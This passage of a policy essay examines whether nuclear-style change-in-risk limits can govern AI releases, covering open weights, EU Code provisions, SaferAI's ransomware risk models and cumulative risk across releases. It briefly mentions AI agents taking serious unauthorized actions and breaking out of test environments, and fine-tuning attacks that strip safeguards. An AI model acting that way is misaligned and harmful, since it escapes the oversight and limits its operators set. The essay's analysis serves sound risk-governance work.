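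Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates this. He points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October partly supports his view. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same ability to decide which fixes to ship first, but they would need to work faster than they do now. Nobody seems to have measured whether open models prevent more attacks than they enable, and the answer probably differs between a well-staffed technology company and a small firm with no usable backup.

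Marginal risk is hard to measure for other reasons too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model's effect on harm after release is complex and depends on context, and that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues made the same point about their own release and recommended looking at absolute risk as well. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

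Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how the model compares with the closed frontier. A release beyond the frontier would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches it would need standardized tests, and one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This would solve the problem a fixed ladder has with weak open models, although someone would still have to define "well below".

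They also recommend releasing a model in stages, and give GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test it, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct, and The Next Web reported that it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Still, the sequence makes sense because it lets a developer collect evidence while it can still withdraw the model. But the developer should measure the added risk at every stage against the baseline from before the first one, or the API will become part of the baseline for the open release.

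### Two provisions of the EU Code

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code requires safeguards that are appropriate to the model's "release and distribution strategy" and can withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks. A company that plans to publish weights therefore can't justify the release with filters that run only on its own servers. Its options under the Code include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first.

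But the Code's wording is only "sufficiently robust", with no figure for the attacker's resources. One assessor might accept a safeguard that survives a few hundred steps of further training, while another might expect it to survive 10,000 steps or an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Without an agreed figure, two companies could comply with the same measure after doing very different amounts of work.

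Another provision, in Commitment 6, exempts a model from the requirements for security against theft and unauthorized access if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The company still has to assess the model's other risks and provide safeguards against misuse. The security duties also end when a company publishes the weights, since anyone can then download them.

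This is a marginal-risk rule, and it depends on what "inferior" means. If open models trail closed ones by four months overall but by six in hacking, a closed model released five months ago could be worse than the best open model on average and still be better at breaking into computers. Exempting it would make a dangerous theft easier. The Code asks signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favors requiring the model to be inferior in every dangerous area. Stating that requirement explicitly would be safer.

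An open release can also exempt other companies' models from security duties. When a developer publishes the most capable open weights to date, those duties may end for every weaker closed model covered by the Code, even though the developer assessed only its own model.

### A higher tier or a stricter limit

Irreversibility is a good reason for a higher tier of rigor. A developer that can't withdraw the model has to find its mistakes before release, so it needs better evidence about anything that could push the result over the limit.

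Some open releases need less than the most thorough analysis. For a small model, a bounding analysis can be enough, provided that its pessimistic assumptions describe the model as attackers could modify it rather than as the developer publishes it.

The case for a stricter limit is weaker, because it rests partly on measuring harm per year. All three releases in the ransomware example would pass a limit of 100 added losses a year, at 31, 38 and 53. If the limit were 100 over the life of the release, the open weights would fail at 158, and the other two would pass easily if the company withdrew the model after three months. Counting losses over the whole period already accounts for irreversibility, so a developer that also lowered the limit for that reason would be counting it twice.

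Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models, which can be consistent with accepting the same amount of harm. Suppose the limit is 35 added losses a year, and a filter removes a quarter of the successful attempts to obtain malware. A model could then have a success rate of up to 87 percent with the filter, but only 65 percent without it. The developer therefore has to treat a less capable model as dangerous if it has no filter.

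A stricter limit would need a separate justification, such as harm that no analysis before release can cover. Attackers may find better ways to use the weights in two years, and other developers' releases may add to the risk. A regulator could reasonably leave a margin for both, but it should state the size of the margin and the reason for it, so that developers don't also include it in their estimates.

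Fine-tuning access needs more rigor than API release for some parts of the risk model but not others. The evidence for refusals and other safeguards inside the model should be nearly as strong as for open weights, because customers can remove them by fine-tuning. The API standard is enough for monitoring, filters and estimates of how long harm could last, provided the company has tested those protections on altered versions of the model and shown that it can find and delete such versions quickly.

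## Whether change-in-risk limits can be made to work for AI

A limit on the harm that a release adds is useful only if someone can estimate that harm well enough to compare it with the limit. For reactors, the NRC has a surrogate measure with a known link to public harm, a baseline specific to each plant, an agreed total for deriving smaller limits, and estimates precise enough to show small differences. AI developers don't fully have any of these, though they are closer to some than to others.

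### What could stand in for core damage

Core damage frequency is a good surrogate measure because engineers agree on what counts as core damage, can estimate how often it will happen, and know roughly how much harm would follow. A serious release from a reactor core also requires core damage, so limiting how often core damage happens covers most of the ways a plant could hurt people nearby. The table below compares three AI events that could serve the same purpose. It is an illustrative proposal that no regulator or developer has adopted.

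| Event | Can anyone count it? | How well does it predict harm? | What does it miss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of a model's weights | Yes, if the company notices | It depends on the thief, the model and what is already public | Misuse through an API, and any harm after an open release |
| A safeguard defeated at scale | Partly, once someone defines "at scale" and searches the logs | Poorly, since many people who get past a filter are only testing it | Open weights, which have no filters to defeat |
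| A serious unauthorized action by an agent | Yes, although companies found some of the 2026 incidents months late | Nobody knows for severe harm | Deliberate misuse by people |

Anthropic's biological weapons filters show how loosely a surrogate can be linked to harm. Most definitions would count the gap in the filters' coverage, which lasted nearly a year, as a defeated safeguard. Sixty-two high-risk exchanges came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises. To estimate the harm from those exchanges, an analyst would need to know how likely each was to help somebody build a weapon. A surrogate is supposed to let the analyst skip that step, which is the difficult part of the estimate.

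Unauthorized actions by agents are easier to count, but the record so far is little help in estimating how often they would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a regulator knows of ten serious incidents, none of which caused a catastrophe. At the 95% confidence level, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as 26%. The chance could also be higher for the next, more capable model.

A surrogate makes estimation easier, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it makes the limit harder to set. Suppose the company in the ransomware example wants to limit added losses to 100 a year, and thinks that one theft of its weights would lead to between 50 and 5,000. The matching limit on thefts could be anything from two a year to one every 50 years.

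Researchers at SaferAI met the same difficulty when they modeled criminals who steal and sell companies' passwords (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). They analyzed the thefts in some depth, but much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords. They only approximated that step, and only for buyers who commit ransomware attacks. They suggest connecting this risk model to a separate one for ransomware. That would be a reasonable way to build a surrogate measure, although each connection would need its own evidence.

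### A baseline that developers share

For misuse, an AI developer's baseline depends on every other model that criminals can use, so it can change suddenly even if the developer does nothing. This is why the company in the ransomware example could honestly report that the same open release adds 46, 14 or zero losses a year.

Koessler and colleagues list the choices someone has to make about the baseline for measuring a change in risk. The baseline could be a world without current AI systems or the world as it is, and the latter could include the company's own models or only its competitors'. A company might also want to count models it expects competitors to release soon, but Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

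They also recommend stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The problem is smaller for harm that starts with the model itself. The chance that a company's agents break out of a test environment depends mostly on the company's own models, containment and monitoring, so the baseline risk can be attributed to one organization, much as a reactor's can. This makes a limit on the change in risk easier to define for internal deployment than for a public release, even though the harm may be just as hard to estimate.

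For misuse, data on attacks carried out without AI is also becoming harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get worse because criminals will use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace. Researchers may then have to recruit participants and compare how well they do with and without a model. SaferAI's baselines rely mostly on data from the last few years before criminals widely adopted AI, which will become more dated.

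Even a good baseline for cybercrime changes a lot from year to year. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. With figures that change this much, a regulator couldn't see the effect of a release that added 1% to total damage.

### Choosing an acceptable total

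The NRC derived its limits from a judgment about how much risk a nuclear plant may add to people's lives. Researchers have said more about how to make that judgment for AI than about what it should be. Koessler and colleagues give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause some amount of damage must not rise by more than some number of percentage points. They leave both numbers blank and think regulators are the most legitimate people to set them.

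They found that regulators in other industries choose the level of a risk limit in three main ways. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, some weigh costs against benefits, and most seem to copy a limit from another industry or country. Many have arrived at the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

Copying the nuclear industry's limit gives impractical results when AI adds to an existing problem. The NRC's safety goals allow a plant to add 0.1% to the comparable risks people already face. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms cause about $102 million of damage a year without AI, at about $815,000 per successful attack. A 0.1% limit would allow roughly $100,000 of extra damage a year, or one extra successful attack every eight years. Hardly any useful model could meet that limit, and nobody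 could check whether it had.

The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. US rules for rocket launches used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues use this case to show that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, since each scenario is only part of the total. An AI company that applied the same limit separately to phishing, ransomware and data theft would allow itself three times as much risk as if it applied that limit to all three combined.

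The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a severity threshold, but a limit would also need a probability, such as one in 10,000 per year.

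In the SaferAI survey *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend combining fixed guarantees with estimates. They suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a model for deployment. They deliberately leave the limits to policymakers. That seems right, since the choice depends on how people value safety against the benefits of AI, which better risk modeling won't settle.

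### How precise the estimates are

SaferAI's cyber estimates show roughly what careful work can currently achieve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into inputs and estimates each one for attackers without AI. Experts judge how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain test problems. A computer then draws random values for all the inputs many thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

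Murray and colleagues applied this to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives the $102 million baseline. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these inputs. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the role of five different experts, and used only the model's estimates for the other eight scenarios.

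The language model's estimates gave these yearly totals for ransomware against small firms:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every problem in both hacking benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the chance that an attack succeeds (0.4% to 15%) and the number of groups (four to 58). The NRC's threshold for a very small change is 1% of the acceptable total. To detect a 1% change here, an analyst would have to detect a difference of about $1 million.

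The difference between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million in the table is a poor measure of how much damage AI adds, because the first figure comes from multiplying best guesses and the second is the peak of a simulated range. Murray and colleagues compared means and found that late-2025 AI increased the damage in this scenario. The human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

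An estimate can even get the direction of a change wrong. In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, the estimated risk was lower with late-2025 AI than without it. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Under the NRC's guidelines, a plant that can show a clear decrease in risk does not have to calculate its total risk. An AI developer using the same rule could get a release approved because its estimation method made risk appear to fall.

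Better methods could remove some of these errors. A developer comparing two versions of a model could draw the shared inputs, such as the number of criminal groups, once per simulation and use them for both versions. Uncertainty about those inputs would then largely cancel out, as uncertainty about phishing did in the earlier example of a small update. The published percentiles describe each row separately, so subtracting one row from the other doesn't give a range for the difference.

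Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could find the inputs they disagreed with, which is a good reason to publish rough numbers.

The order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use can hide a change in risk. Their matrix has ten risk levels and combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. As Murray and colleagues summarize it, the likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If these are 50%, 10% and 4%, the likelihood is 2 in 1,000. If a new version doubles the chance of misuse, the likelihood rises to 4 in 1,000 but stays in the same band, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The bands could support a rough limit on total risk, but a limit on change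 in risk that relied on them would miss the doubling.

### Missing scenarios and linked inputs

Risk models cover only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many estimates may be only lower bounds. In developing SaferAI's nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, so they would need many more to cover total cyber risk. They also favored attacks that have been common, and acknowledge that their approach can't handle a completely new kind of attack.

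Any risk left out of the estimates cancels out if it is the same before and after a release. That may be true for a small update, but a much more capable model could add the most risk in scenarios that nobody included, because those scenarios were impossible without it. A lower bound on the added harm can show that a release exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one, so on present evidence a change-in-risk limit would be more useful for stopping releases than for approving them.

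Some omissions make the estimate too high. SaferAI's risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve. A company with strong filters, or one that gives defenders early access, might add much less harm than estimated. Because other omissions make the estimate too low, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the added harm.

Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Linked inputs affect the width of the range as well as the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst multiplies four uncertain inputs, and the 95th percentile of each is three times its median. If the inputs are independent, some errors offset others, and the 95th percentile of the product is nine times its median. If all four move together, it is 81 times. (The inputs follow the lognormal pattern described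 below. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a real range would often be narrower.)

### Why wide uncertainty raises the mean

If AI limits applied to means, as the NRC's guidelines do, the width of the range could decide whether a release passed. An estimate that comes from multiplying many uncertain inputs often follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that bell curve, then:

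- the 95th percentile divided by the median is e^(1.645σ)
- the mean divided by the median is e^(σ²/2)

If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, σ is ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is then e^0.98, or about 2.7 times the median. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, σ doubles to 2.80 and its square quadruples, so the mean is e^3.92, or about 50 times the median.

Suppose the limit on the losses a release may add in a year is 100, and four analysts each give a median estimate of 10.

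| 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the true figure is above the mean | Is the mean within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 12 | 37% | Yes |
| 100 | 27 | 24% | Yes |
| 300 | 85 | 15% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 504 | 8% | No |

The fourth analyst is about 80% sure that the release would add fewer than 100 losses, but their mean estimate is five times the limit. This is sensible, because a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit, possibly by a lot, is a good reason for caution. But the decision depends on the upper end of the range, where there is usually the least evidence.

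In the SaferAI study, for example, the mean of the human experts' combined estimate for ransomware against small firms was above the estimate's 75th percentile. This happens in a lognormal estimate when the 95th percentile is more than about nine times the median.

A company could exploit this by claiming to be more certain than it is. The fourth analyst's release would pass if the company replaced the 1,000 with 300, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that 300 was wrong. Using medians wouldn't help, since all four estimates would pass and the warning in the last row would disappear.

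Another option is to limit the chance of a bad outcome, for instance by requiring a company to show at most a 5% chance of more than 100 added losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected amount of harm. Only the first two of the four estimates would pass, although the company would still have an incentive to understate its uncertainty.

### Six small releases a year

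Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 in 100 per year and that developers together make six releases a year. If each release adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance and the regulator allows up to 2 in 1,000 per release, every release passes.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Increase over the level just before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.1% | 10% |
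| Sixth, at the end of year one | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Twelfth, at the end of year two | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Thirtieth, at the end of year five | 4.0% | 2.6% |

After five years the yearly chance of a catastrophe has quadrupled. If each year's releases all came out in January, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the five years would be about 13%, compared with 5% without any releases. The last column also shows why the limit should be absolute. A developer that reported relative increases would seem to be getting more careful, even though each release adds as much risk as the first. With order-of-magnitude bands, the total would stay in the 1% to 10% band for 90 releases, or 15 years.

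Small changes can also add up at a reactor, but one operator keeps a list of them and one agency reads it. The six AI releases might come from six companies, each of which knows only its own estimate.

The example assumes that each addition to risk lasts. That holds for published weights, but a hosted model mostly stops contributing to risk if the company withdraws it when launching the next one.

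Several developers can also each claim to add no risk, even when their models together add some. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same week, and together the models raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. Each company can say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because criminals could use either of the other two. All three are right, but adding up their claimed increases gives zero, which misses the whole rise in risk. The ordinary legal test of causation, under which a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, has the same problem when either of two causes would have been enough to cause it.

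### Possible repairs

The repairs below are proposals that no regulator or developer has adopted as a general system for limiting AI risk. They address different parts of the problem, and some could be combined.

A fixed reference date would stop the baseline from rising with each release. Every developer would measure added risk against the tools available on, say, January 1, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does something similar in one of its biology thresholds, which compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. But the comparison would get harder every year, because somebody would have to preserve the old models and find test participants willing to work without newer ones.

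Using a fixed date also counts the same harm more than once. The table shows what the three companies above would report under different rules if the true increase were 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Each company reports | Sum of the reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count rivals' models as already available | 0 | 0 |
| Compare with a date before all three releases | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Divide the joint increase equally | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

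The last row uses the Shapley value, which averages what each participant would add across every possible order of arrival. Each company would be first in a third of the orders and would add nothing in the rest. Murray and colleagues use the same method to divide an increase in risk among the inputs of a risk model. The Shapley value gives the right total, and no company benefits from waiting for a rival to go first. But someone has to estimate the joint effect of all the companies' models, and the companies are unlikely to share the evidence needed for that with each other.

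A cumulative budget would cap the total risk from everything a developer currently offers. With a cap of 3 in 1,000, a company planning six releases at 1 in 1,000 each would have to choose three of them, add safeguards, or withdraw older models to make room. It would gain nothing by splitting one release into several. Any weights it had published would keep counting toward the cap, which is a reasonable way to account for irreversibility. The budget would have to use mean risk estimates, because means can be added to get the mean of the total and medians generally can't be combined that way. But errors in the estimates would add up too. If every estimate were ten times too low, a company could impose ten times the permitted risk while complying on paper.

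Sector-wide totals address the shared baseline most directly. A regulator would estimate the risk from all available models and tighten the rules for everyone as it approached the limit. The estimate would need evidence from both companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. The regulator would also need authority over the developers whose models add substantially to the total. If a foreign company published weights that used up the whole allowance, the regulator could do nothing about the copies, and stopping domestic releases might not bring the total down. A high total would then be more useful as a signal to strengthen defenses than as a reason to refuse the next release.

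The least ambitious fix, and the easiest to start with, is to compare only versions of the same model, as in the sorting rule for updates described earlier. A developer could limit the increase in risk at each step of its known scenarios, measured against one fully assessed reference version, without having to agree with others on a sector-wide total. This would cover many routine updates, but for a much more capable model or one with access to new tools, the developer would need evidence about the total risk as well as the change.
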